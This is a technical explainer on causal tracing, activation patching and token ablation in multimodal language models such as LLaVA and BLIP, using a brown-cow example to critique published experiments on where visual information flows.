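# Causal tracing of visual information in multimodal language models such as LLaVA and BLIP

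## How an image reaches the language model, and what it means to use a concept

A multimodal language model takes a picture and some text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about the picture. Causal tracing is a family of experiments on such models. A researcher runs the model, changes the numbers inside it at one place, and measures how the answer changes. If the answer does change, something that affects it passes through that place. Several groups have applied the method to LLaVA and BLIP, two openly available models, to find where information from an image is held and how it reaches the answer.

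Such a finding does not necessarily show that the model handles colour as a property in its own right, because information about a cow's colour can pass through a vector without the model doing so. Many experiments cannot distinguish these two cases, though some can.

*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey et al., 2023) illustrates its method with a photograph of a cow and the answer "brown". We will use this example throughout and suppose that the question is "What colour is the animal?"

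### LLaVA-1.5: image tokens in front of the question

In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 from an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The image encoder is CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The language model is Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) report that the language model accounts for more than 95% of the parameters in the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5.

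CLIP takes in the cow photo at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, 576 in all. After 24 layers, as specified in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), it produces one vector per patch. Information passes between patches in both directions, so the vector for a patch on the cow's flank can already hold information about the field behind it, and the vector for a patch of grass can hold information about the cow.

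The connecting network, or projector, then turns each CLIP vector into a vector of the size the language model uses for words. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers go in and 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers, the width of the 13B model, come out. The projector was a single matrix in the first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), and is a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. Its output vectors, called image tokens, become part of the language model's input sequence, where each represents one patch of the image.

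*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a first training stage in which CLIP and the language model stay fixed and only the projector learns. The projector is trained on pairs of images and captions so that the language model can reproduce the caption. This objective does not require the image token for a brown patch to resemble the word "brown". Neo and colleagues note that the projector's output has no meaning when decoded into vocabulary.

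The language model receives the 576 image tokens first and then the text. The question tokens are those of "What colour is the animal?" From the last position of the prompt, the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary as the first word of the answer. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to give short answers when a prompt ends with "Answer the question using a single word or phrase". This is convenient for tracing because the first word then gives the answer, such as "Brown", instead of starting a sentence such as "The animal is brown".

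Vicuna has 32 layers in the 7B version and 40 in the 13B version. Every position holds a vector, its activation, and each layer updates that vector by addition:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the activation at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $f$ comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions with weights that depend on the input. Attention is the only link between positions. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to trace information with attention knockout, which blocks chosen positions from attending to other chosen positions. Attention in these language models is also causal, meaning that a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

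It follows that the image tokens cannot depend on the question. They start out independent of it, because neither CLIP nor the projector receives the question. And if they are independent of it after one layer, they are independent of it after the next, since that layer computes them only from positions at or before their own. Ask "How many animals are there?" about the same photo, and the activations of the 576 image tokens stay the same at all 32 layers, 18,432 vectors in total. (The argument needs the image to come first. With the question in front of the image it fails.)

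If the question affects which visual information the model uses, it therefore does so when later positions attend to the image tokens. This limits what researchers can conclude from the image tokens alone. Suppose a researcher decodes "brown" from the tokens on the cow's flank at layer 20. The same "brown" would be there if the user had asked about the weather, so the question about colour did not cause it to appear.

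Information about the colour can reach the last position by two routes. In the direct route, the last position attends to the image tokens. In the text-mediated route, the question tokens attend to the image tokens, and the last position then attends to the question tokens. LLaVA's architecture allows both, so an experiment is needed to find out which one the model uses to answer.

### BLIP: an image outside the text sequence

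In *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), the image never enters the text sequence. For question answering, the image encoder divides a 384 by 384 pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which again gives a 24 by 24 grid. One extra vector for the whole image brings the total to the 577 patch embeddings that Palit and colleagues report.

The question goes into a 12-layer question encoder. In each layer, the question positions first attend to one another in both directions, then to the 577 patch embeddings. The second step is called cross-attention because text positions attend to image embeddings. A feed-forward network completes the layer. The encoder outputs one vector per question token, now with image information mixed in. A 12-layer answer decoder takes these vectors and generates "brown".

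BLIP's patch embeddings do not depend on the question either. All 12 layers of its question encoder receive the same 577 vectors, whereas LLaVA's image tokens change from layer to layer of the language model. Studies that track this change therefore cannot be repeated on BLIP.

The text-mediated route is also the only one in BLIP, because the answer decoder gets all its image information from the question encoder's output. Finding visual information at BLIP's question positions therefore confirms what the architecture already implies. The same finding would be more informative in LLaVA, whose architecture doesn't determine whether visual information takes this route.

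Later BLIP models have a different layout. InstructBLIP places a module called the Q-Former, which Liu and colleagues describe as instruction-aware, between the image encoder and the language model. The image vectors can therefore vary with the question, so the argument about LLaVA's ordering does not apply to InstructBLIP.

### Activation patching and the recovery score

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another and measuring how the answer changes. Many papers call it causal tracing. For the cow it takes three runs:

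1. In the clean run, the model receives the intact photo and the question. The researcher stores the activations and notes the probability of "brown".
2. In the corrupted run, the question is the same but the image input is damaged, for instance by random noise. The probability of "brown" falls.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the damaged input again, but at one position and one layer the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored one from the clean run. The later layers then compute on from this mixture without further interference.

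The recovery score is the share of the lost probability that the patch brings back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If "brown" has probability 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the score is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean-run probability. The score is negative when the patch makes the right answer less likely than it was in the corrupted run.

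The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. If a drug causes headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, for example, part of the drug's effect on their health comes through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) as the intermediate variables. They gave language models such as GPT-2 prompts like "The nurse said that", replaced "nurse" with "man", and measured how much of the resulting shift from "she" to "he" passed through a given component.

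Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave the method its three-run form in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their prompts stated facts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", with "Seattle" as the expected next word. They added noise to the vectors of the subject's name and then restored single activations. The total effect is the difference between the clean and corrupted probabilities, and the indirect effect is the difference between the patched and corrupted probabilities. The recovery score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 points, a ratio of about 0.47. Palit and colleagues later applied the procedure to BLIP and present their tool as the first for causal tracing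 in a vision-language model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula on a scale from 0 to 100.

A score of 0.5 does not mean that half of the information sits at the patched place, because probabilities respond unevenly to changes inside the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a word's logit, its raw score before conversion into a probability, can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They most trust the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer. The score can also mislead when its denominator, the drop in probability caused by the damage, is small. If the damage lowers "brown" only from 0.90 to 0.85, a shift of 0.025 already counts as a recovery of 0.5.

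What the damage removes matters more in the cow example. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces only the difference between the two inputs. Heavy noise over the whole photo hides both the colour and the fact that the animal is a cow. A patch that restores only "cow" might then raise the probability of "brown", because many cows are brown and the language model's training text mentions them. The score would look like evidence that the patch carried colour information, even though it carried none. Using a photo of a black cow in the same pose for the corrupted run would avoid this, because the two inputs would differ in little except colour.

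### Necessary and sufficient

Patching can go in two directions. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, which they call noising, tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the answer. They warn that the two are not symmetric. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, sorts its patching modes by the same distinction.

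Restoring a token and damaging it can lead to different conclusions about whether the token matters. In the first of two imaginary versions of the cow model, the colour reaches two question tokens, "colour" and "animal", and the last position can read it from either. Restoring either token in the corrupted run brings "brown" back, so each is sufficient. Damaging only one of them in the clean run doesn't change the answer, because the last position can still read the colour from the other, so neither is necessary. A researcher who ran only the noising test would conclude that the question tokens do not matter.

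In the second version, the answer depends on two pieces of information from different positions, which part of the image is the animal and what colour that part is. Damaging either one in the clean run destroys the answer, so both are necessary. But when both are damaged, restoring only one does not bring the answer back, so the denoising test would miss them.

Real networks contain arrangements like the first. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are attention heads that do little in the intact model but take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the disabled head looked less than a third as important as it was.

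Tests of sufficiency can also mislead because an activation from a late layer already contains the results of all the layers before it. Restoring the last position after the final layer gives complete recovery by construction, since the model computes its answer from that vector alone. Meng and colleagues therefore called their strong effects at the end of the network unsurprising and based their argument on the earlier effects, in the middle layers.

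### Four claims about the colour brown

A finding about one location in the model, such as the question token "animal" at layer 15, can support claims of very different strength. The names for these claims below are working labels, not established terms.

1. The colour is *present* there if someone can decode it from the activation.
2. It is *routed* through there if an intervention on it at that place can change the answer.
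3. It is *read by default* from there if the intact model, with nothing damaged or blocked, takes the colour from that place.
4. It is *used as a concept* there if changing only the colour at that place changes the answers to questions about colour and nothing else.

Presence is the easiest to establish. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the colour from activations. Another is the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix and lists the words that score highest. The model normally uses this matrix to convert its final activation into word scores. Neo and colleagues credit the technique to a 2020 post by nostalgebraist and apply it to image tokens. If "brown" scored highest for a token, that would be evidence that the colour is present.

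Vig and colleagues give the standard objection to relying on probes alone. A probe shows that activations correlate with a property, but the activations may encode that property by coincidence, without affecting the model's output. A probe's failure to decode a property is also weak evidence that the property is absent, because a different probe might have succeeded.

Showing how the colour is routed requires an intervention, and patching in either direction can provide one. But the colour may be able to travel through a position that the intact model does not normally rely on. Suppose the last position normally gets "brown" directly from the image tokens on the flank, while the question token "animal" holds a copy of the colour that goes unused. If a researcher blocks the direct route, the last position may use that copy instead, in which case patching the copy will change the answer. The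 question token is then a fallback route: it carries the answer when the usual route is blocked, but the intact model does not depend on it.

To show that the model reads the colour there by default, the researcher has to remove the colour from that one place, leave the rest of the model intact, and find that the answer gets worse. The removal must also not disrupt the model in other ways. Overwriting an activation with zeros can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and Heimersheim and Nanda, as well as *reward-lens*, caution against reading too much into the resulting damage. If the answer does not get worse, either the intact model never read the colour there, or it did but used a fallback once the colour was removed.

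An activation holds many pieces of information at once, and a patch normally moves all of them together, so patching does not by itself isolate a concept. Heimersheim and Nanda see the main advantage of patching over cruder methods as being able to choose two inputs that differ in only one respect. Interchange patching uses this by swapping activations between two intact images with different correct answers.

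Suppose a researcher replaces brown with black at the cow's position and changes nothing else. If the model uses colour as a concept there, it should now answer "black" to "What colour is the animal?", and its answer to "Is the animal brown?" should change from yes to no. It should still answer "cow" to "What animal is this?" A late activation at the last position would probably fail this test, even though patching it has a large effect on the answer to the first question. That activation may encode the word "brown" as the next output rather than the colour of an object. If it were copied into a run with the question "Is the animal brown?", the model could answer "brown" instead of yes or no.

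The condition that nothing else changes can only hold approximately. A researcher can check only a limited number of other questions, and some of those answers should change. For example, a cow's breed depends partly on its colour, so a model that named a different breed for a black cow would be using the concept correctly. Questions unrelated to colour, such as how many animals are in the photo, are better controls.

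## Corrupting the input and restoring activations

Researchers have corrupted the inputs of multimodal models in several ways for corrupt-and-restore patching. Some added noise to the image, either to the pixels or to the vectors that the image encoder computes from them. Others left the image unchanged and changed words in the question. The layers found to matter were the last ones in BLIP, and either the first few or the middle ones in LLaVA. These differences come partly from the type of corruption, because restoring an activation can only recover information that the corruption removed.

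### Noise on BLIP's image embeddings

Palit and colleagues took their questions from COCO-QA, a dataset of photographs paired with questions that have one-word answers. BLIP answered 80.23% of the colour questions correctly, but only 26.30% of the location questions and 3.27% of the counting questions. The counting score is so low because BLIP tends to write digits where the dataset has number words. The researchers traced only the colour questions because they wanted to explain something the model does well.

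The researchers damaged the image by multiplying all 577 patch embeddings by noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. A factor drawn from this distribution is negative about 42% of the time and has a root mean square of about 5, so the damaged embeddings tend to be several times larger than the intact ones. The paper describes a single instance of noise per image. If that instance is one number, all the embeddings are multiplied by the same factor, which preserves the contrast between the cow's patches and the grass except for its scale and possibly its sign.

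They then restored one activation at a time, at one question token and one layer, and computed the recovery score. On average over 200 samples, restoring activations in the question encoder had a marked effect only in the last layer (layer 11, counting from 0), at all question tokens. In the answer decoder, the effect was concentrated in layers 9 to 11.

Palit and colleagues offer two explanations. Vision may play no part in BLIP's computation until the final layers, so that the model processes the image and question separately before then. Alternatively, the final layers may override the earlier ones, which could still weakly influence the answer.

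Another possible explanation is BLIP's architecture. If a researcher restores the question token "animal" after layer 4, its vector is clean, but layer 5 attends again to the damaged image and to the other question tokens, which are still damaged. The same happens in every layer up to 11. The decoder receives only the output of layer 11, so only a vector restored there reaches it without further damage. Noise therefore enters BLIP's question encoder twelve times, whereas it entered only once, at the input, when Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2.

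This alone would not produce such a sharp pattern if each of the 12 layers contributed an equal share of the colour information and the answer depended linearly on the sum. Restoring layer 10 would then recover eleven twelfths as much as restoring layer 11, and the score would climb in even steps instead of jumping at the end. But the damaged embeddings are also too large. For given attention weights, what cross-attention brings in grows with the size of the embeddings, so attending to the damaged image just once could swamp the clean content that a vector has accumulated. Every layer before the last would then score near zero, even if it was important for processing the image in the intact model.

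The decoder has the same problem because it keeps attending to encoder output that is still corrupted. A strong effect in its last layer is unsurprising, as it was in GPT-2.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the clean image to some encoder layers and the damaged image to others. If BLIP doesn't use the image until the later layers, damaging it for layers 0 to 9 only should leave "brown" intact. If the answer gets worse, the earlier layers were using the image. Palit and colleagues propose restoring the clean image embedding at several points at once as future work, which would be a step towards this test. Without such a test, their result shows that the colour is routed through the encoder's output, which the architecture already guarantees, but not that the earlier layers ignore the image.

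The strength of the noise matters here too. Palit and colleagues varied the standard deviation from 0.1 to 30 and averaged the recovery score over all layers and tokens. The average fell as the noise grew, levelled off, and was negative at a few settings. They chose 5 as a compromise between noise so weak that patching becomes trivial and noise so strong that restoration becomes impossible. (They take the score to be 1 when there is no noise, although the formula gives zero divided by zero there.)

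This curve averages over layers, so it cannot show whether the pattern across layers depends on the noise strength. If oversized embeddings overwhelm the restored vectors, weaker noise should reveal effects in earlier layers. The falling average fits that prediction, but comparing the layer-by-layer map at a standard deviation of 5 with one at 0.5 would be a much better test.

### Changing the words that point to the image

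In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) traced a 7B version of LLaVA and a multimodal version of Phi-2, a smaller language model. They used questions that require the model to recognise something in a picture and then recall a fact about it, such as "Which city is this building located in?" with a photo of the Space Needle. They call the words that refer to the picture, here "this building", the visual constraint.

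Their dataset, VQA-Constraints, marks these words in each question. It draws on OK-VQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about images, and on two text-only sets, one about film directors and one about well-known people and places. For the text-only sets, the researchers replaced names with phrases such as "this director" and collected matching pictures from Bing. GPT-4 did the marking for most questions, and the researchers corrected its mistakes. The paper gives a total of 9,700 questions with only a visual constraint, although the three parts it lists (5,000, 1,500 and 1,200) add up to 7,700.

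Basu and colleagues first tried the standard method. They added Gaussian noise to all the image tokens, 576 in LLaVA and 729 in the Phi-2 model, and to the phrase in the question. Restoring activations did not recover the answer at any layer, even when they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. They explain that so much noise makes it hard to return the model to a clean state, whereas in text-only models the noise usually affects fewer than five tokens.

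They therefore left the image intact and changed the phrase. In the damaged run, the question about the Space Needle photo became "Which city is Taj Mahal located in?", which needs no image, and the probability of "Seattle" fell. They then restored the outputs of attention or of the feed-forward networks (MLPs) from the clean run and measured how many percentage points "Seattle" gained. They did not divide this gain by the total loss, so their numbers are not recovery scores.

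Basu and colleagues found that restoring the feed-forward output of a single layer in LLaVA was enough to recover the answer, and that the effect was concentrated in layers 1 to 4. When they traced the text-only language model on questions that name the subject, the effect lay in layers 4 to 7 and appeared only when they restored five layers together. The Phi-2 model also showed early effects. The researchers conclude that multimodal models retrieve stored facts from earlier layers than text-only models do.

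The order of the prompt affects what this design can detect. Basu and colleagues write the model's input as image tokens followed by text tokens, the same order as in LLaVA-1.5. The activations at the image tokens are therefore identical in both runs. Restoring one of them replaces a vector with an exact copy, so the effect is necessarily zero, however much the model relies on that token to recognise the Space Needle.

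The same is true of the question tokens before the phrase, "Which city is". An effect can only appear from "this building" onwards, and even there it need not involve visual information. Suppose a researcher replaces the input vectors of "Taj Mahal" with those of "this building" before the first layer. This makes the damaged run identical to the clean run and fully restores the answer "Seattle". But these are ordinary word vectors, which contain nothing about the picture. They only make the question refer to the picture again, so that later layers can identify the Space Needle from the intact image tokens.

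Restoring a feed-forward output in layers 1 to 4 is slightly less extreme, because attention may already have brought some image information to the phrase. But the trace doesn't distinguish the two cases. Effects in the earliest layers may also not be specific to the task. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) saw large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 and set them aside, because the model's first feed-forward network strongly influences the output on any task. It is not known whether the same is true of LLaVA's language model, but a test on an unrelated task could show this.

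The comparison with the text-only model has a similar weakness. That model had to recognise a name such as "Space Needle" by combining several tokens and recalling what they refer to. LLaVA's restored positions held "this building", a common phrase that needs much less processing. The layers identified in LLaVA might be earlier because the phrase is easier to process, rather than because the model retrieves facts earlier.

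Studies also differ in how many layers they restore together, which affects the size of the peaks. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several feed-forward layers jointly in GPT-2 XL with restoring each one alone and adding up the effects. Joint restoration gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, possibly because it keeps damaged information from flowing back in between the restored layers. Peaks found with one layer and with five are therefore hard to compare. The same caution applies to questions that add a textual condition, such as a film's year, because Basu and colleagues had to restore at least six layers together to see an effect of the added words. That effect then extended into the middle layers. They take this as a sign that such questions draw on more stored knowledge.

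They also looked at how information reaches the last position, but without intervening. For each layer, they computed the size of the vector that attention carries there from the last word of the phrase. The size was largest in layers 16 and 17, and larger for correct answers than for wrong ones. Averaged over those two layers, it predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probability of the answer word was a better predictor, at 0.76. Their claim that the last 36 or so image tokens transfer most of the image information rests on the same kind of measurement. A large vector makes a layer a good candidate for an intervention, but the vector may have no influence on the answer.

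The patching experiment locates where the model detects that the question refers to the image. To find where it identifies the Space Needle, a researcher would have to keep the question fixed and change the image.

### Noise on the picture, with seven groups of tokens

In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, another openly available model. They call their method fine-grained cross-modal causal tracing and published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

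They selected 500 images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and asked about objects that were present, in the form "Is there a dog in the image?", with an instruction to answer yes or no. They recorded the probability of "yes", added Gaussian noise to the whole picture, and restored activations from the clean run. Instead of restoring single positions, they sorted the positions into seven groups:

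- image tokens before the object's region;
- image tokens of the object itself;
- image tokens after the object's region;
- text tokens near the boundary between image and text;
- the text tokens that name the object;
- late text tokens;
- the last position.

For each group and layer, the researchers separately restored the attention output, the feed-forward network output, and the full activation. With seven groups and 32 layers, this gives 672 combinations per model. The paper plots the recovery scores but does not give them in a table.

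Restoring the full activation had its strongest effect at the image tokens in layers 0 to 10 and at the last position in layers 18 to 31. Both results are expected, because restoring the image tokens early removes the damage at its source, and the last position already contains the answer by the final layers. The shift from the image tokens to the last position around layer 14 is more informative, since the architecture does not determine where it happens.

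The separate results for attention are also harder to explain as a consequence of the model's structure, because an attention output is only what one layer adds and doesn't automatically contain everything from the layers before. Li and colleagues found a strong effect of attention at the last position in the middle layers. In a separate measurement on 3,000 questions, the attention weights from the last position to the object's image tokens and to its name rose sharply around layer 15.

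For the feed-forward networks, the effect moved from the object's image tokens in early layers to the word for the object in middle layers, and then to the last position. The effect at the object word is evidence for the text-mediated route. Both runs use the same question, so if restoring the activation at "dog" raises the probability of "yes", the restored difference must come from the picture. Basu and colleagues could not establish this because the words differed between their runs.

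However, this shows only that visual information is routed through the word "dog", not that the intact model reads it there by default. The last position may rely on the word only as a fallback because the image tokens are noisy. The effect of attention at the last position does not identify the route either, because the restored vector may contain information from the image tokens, from "dog", or from both. Only blocking one of these sources would show which it was.

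The numbers have three further problems. First, the groups differ in size. An object may cover dozens of image tokens, while the last position is a single token, and restoring more tokens is more likely to have an effect. Second, the noise hides the whole scene, including things that make a dog likely, such as a lead or a basket. Third, the correct answer is always "yes", so any patch that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" would count as restoring its perception of the object. Running the same patches on questions about absent objects would test for this, because a patch that carries information about the picture should not make "yes" more likely there.

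Li and colleagues obtained clear traces with Gaussian noise on the model family for which Basu and colleagues had obtained none, so the noise itself may not have been the obstacle. Noise on pixels passes through CLIP, so the language model receives the kind of vectors that CLIP and the projector produce for a noisy photo. Noise added directly to the image tokens can produce vectors unlike any that occur for a real picture. Basu and colleagues also restored one position at a time, and a single clean image token among 575 noisy ones may give the model little to recognise. Their questions were harder too, since identifying a building and recalling its city takes more than detecting a dog. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

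### Intermediate Representation Injection

From their trace, Li and colleagues derived a method to reduce hallucination, which here means describing objects that are not in the picture. Intermediate Representation Injection takes what attention added at the last position in the middle layers and adds some of it again in later layers. For a later layer $\ell$, the new attention output is

$$\tilde a^{\ell} = a^{\ell} + \lambda \sum_{k < \ell} R_k \, a^{k}$$

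where $k$ runs over the three layers with the highest recovery scores, $R_k$ is the score of layer $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength (0.26 for LLaVA-1.5-7B). The method applies this at up to ten layers and then rescales the result to the length of the original output. It treats the feed-forward outputs in the same way, and requires no training.

The main test was POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image. Its three versions differ in how they choose the absent objects. The hardest, the adversarial version, asks about absent objects that often appear with those in the image. Accuracy on it rose from 78.96% to 85.17% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across three models and all three versions, the gains were between 2.6 and 6.5 percentage points. They were smaller for two newer models, at 0.55 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and 1.02 for InternVL2-8B. On CHAIR, which counts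 invented objects in image descriptions, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 52.8 to 34.6 on one measure and from 15.9 to 11.5 on the other (lower is better).

The best evidence on whether these gains support the mechanism is a comparison of layers on the adversarial questions. When the researchers restricted the injection to the first ten layers, accuracy was 78.46%, slightly below that of the unmodified model. With the last ten layers, it was 80.42%. Amplifying something in the middle layers is therefore useful, as the trace suggested.

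Other comparisons are less favourable:

| Version of the method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B without injection | 78.96 |
| Full method | 85.17 |
| Feed-forward outputs only | 85.07 |
| Attention outputs only | 84.93 |
| Full activations instead of separate outputs | 84.50 |
| No weighting by recovery score | 84.42 |

Li and colleagues' main finding concerned attention at the last position, yet leaving attention out of the method lowers the score by only 0.10 points. Using the recovery scores as weights accounts for 0.75 points of the total gain of 6.21. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on these details of the trace, and many explanations of what the middle layers do would have led to a similar method.

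Part of the gain may also come from a greater readiness to answer "yes". On the version of POPE with randomly chosen absent objects, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 83.29% to 89.76%, and its F1 score, which combines the precision of its "yes" answers with the share of present objects it detects, rose from 81.33 to 89.32. Assuming that half the questions concern present objects, these scores imply that wrong "no" answers fell from about 13.6 to 7.2 per hundred questions while wrong "yes" answers stayed at about 3, so nearly all the improvement came from correctly answering "yes" about objects that were present.

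That can't fully explain the results, though. On the adversarial version, the same calculation gives about three fewer errors of each kind per hundred questions, and the CHAIR result doesn't involve yes/no answers. A useful control would be to inject middle-layer outputs from an unrelated photo, which should not help if the method works by strengthening information about the objects in the picture. If they helped almost as much, the gains would be weak evidence for that explanation.

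### How the choice of damage decides what a trace finds

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the type of corruption matters, using text-only models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared adding Gaussian noise to important words with replacing those words by similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. Across their settings, peaks were 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with replacement. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, replacement gave sharper peaks, by a factor of up to 4.

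They also looked at what noise does inside the network. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the end. In intact sentences, these heads had an average attention weight of 0.58 on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", their attention was split between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). When the researchers instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which made "John" the right answer, the heads worked normally with the names exchanged.

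This affected how well restoration worked. Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that guide the copying heads and measured the recovery using logits. Recovery was 1.04 after replacement, which is a full recovery, but only 0.49 after noise. The noise had removed a name and also disrupted the mechanism that uses it.

The same could happen with a noisy picture. A restored vector might contain the cow's colour, but noise elsewhere could disrupt the attention that normally picks it up. The recovery score would then be low, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the vector did not matter. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible, because it gives the model an ordinary input. For pictures, this means using a second photo instead of noise, as the tracing method NOTICE does.

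The results also depend on which part of the input is corrupted. Using the same model and task, Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three main copying heads when they changed the second "John". When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three in five of six combinations of corruption method and metric. Basu and colleagues' choice to change the question rather than the image had larger consequences, because it removed the image tokens from the trace altogether.

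Their metric, probability, can also miss components that work against the right answer, as Zhang and Nanda show. If corrupting the input has already pushed the probability of "Seattle" close to zero, restoring a component cannot lower it noticeably, even if that component promotes a different city. The difference between two logits has no such lower limit.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise trying several corrupted inputs and tracking what each one changes. For example, researchers can translate the prompt "The Colosseum is in" into Italian to find where a model represents the language, or change it to "The Louvre is in" to find where it processes the landmark. The table applies this approach to LLaVA, using the brown cow and the question "What colour is the animal?"

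| Damaged input | What differs between the runs | What a restored activation might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole photo | Everything in the picture | The colour, the kind of animal, or the scene |
| Noise over the cow only | The cow, including traces of it that CLIP has spread to other patches | The colour, the kind of animal, or its shape |
| "What colour is the grass?" | The thing the question is about | The word "animal", or visual information selected because of it |
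| "What kind of animal is this?" | The property the question is about | The request for a colour, or the colour itself |
| A photo of a black cow in the same pose | The colour | The colour of the cow, or "brown" as the coming answer |

In the two rows that change the question, restoring an image token has no effect. The black cow gives the narrowest difference, but patching between the two photos would miss the step where LLaVA finds the animal in the picture, because it does this in the same way for a brown cow and a black one. To trace that step, a researcher could use a photo of a brown cow to the left of a black horse, ask for the colour of the animal on the left, then swap the two animals. The correct answer changes from "brown" to "black", although the picture contains the same animals and colours.

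## Replacing image tokens to find where object information sits

Token ablation helps show where an intact model gets its visual information, whereas restoring activations in a damaged run only shows where that information can pass. The researcher keeps the photo and question the same, replaces some of the image tokens with an average vector, and checks whether the answer gets worse. For example, if the model misses a cow in the photo when the tokens covering it are replaced, but not when the same number of tokens elsewhere are replaced, the model was relying on the tokens covering the cow.

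### Mean ablation in LLaVA-1.5

Neo and colleagues wanted to know whether information about an object stays at the image tokens that cover it or sits in register tokens. Register tokens are a few background patches with unusually large vectors. Darcet and colleagues had found these patches in image encoders, where they seemed to describe the image as a whole. Either location is possible because CLIP's patches exchange information through all its layers.

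They first computed the average image token, $\bar e$, over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then chose a set $S$ of positions in the test image and replaced the projector's output there with $\bar e$ before the language model's first layer. They left the other image tokens unchanged.

The sequence keeps its 576 positions, but those in $S$ no longer hold anything about this particular image. The researchers used the mean to keep the replaced tokens similar in size to real ones. (It can do so only roughly, since an average of vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves.)

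The photographs came from COCO and passed two filters. The first kept simple images with fewer than four annotated objects, in which the target appeared only once and covered 1,000 to 2,000 square pixels (2–4% of the image, according to the paper). The second kept a photo only if the model identified the target object in the original but not after the researchers covered that object with noise. This left 4,318 images.

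They measured the damage in three ways:

- The model describes the image, and the object's name either appears in the description or doesn't.
- The model answers "Is there a [object] in this image?"
- The model answers an open question such as "What is on the bed?", with the beginning of the reply, "It is a", already filled in. The researchers wrote these questions by hand for 100 images.

They chose the tokens to replace in five ways: the object's own tokens; those plus one or two rings of neighbours; register tokens, defined as those whose norm (vector length) is more than two standard deviations from the mean; random tokens; and the tokens scored highest by Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each input contributed to the "Yes" answer. The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's initially correct answers that became wrong.

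| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Object and two rings | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Highest gradient scores | 20 | 33 | 21 | 18 |
| Highest gradient scores | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 250 | 24 | 0 | 17 |

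According to the original table's caption, a lower percentage means a greater impact, but the column headings label the figures as decreases, so a higher percentage would mean a greater impact. Only the second reading makes sense, because under the first, 40 random tokens would matter more than the object's tokens.

The abstract's claim that accuracy drops by over 70% applies to replacing the object's tokens together with their neighbours. Replacing only the object's own tokens lowers accuracy much less, and on the yes/no question the drop is slightly smaller than from replacing 20 tokens chosen by gradient. The evidence for localisation is strongest in the second row, where replacing an average of 33.4 tokens around the object lowers accuracy more than replacing the 40 tokens with the highest gradient scores.

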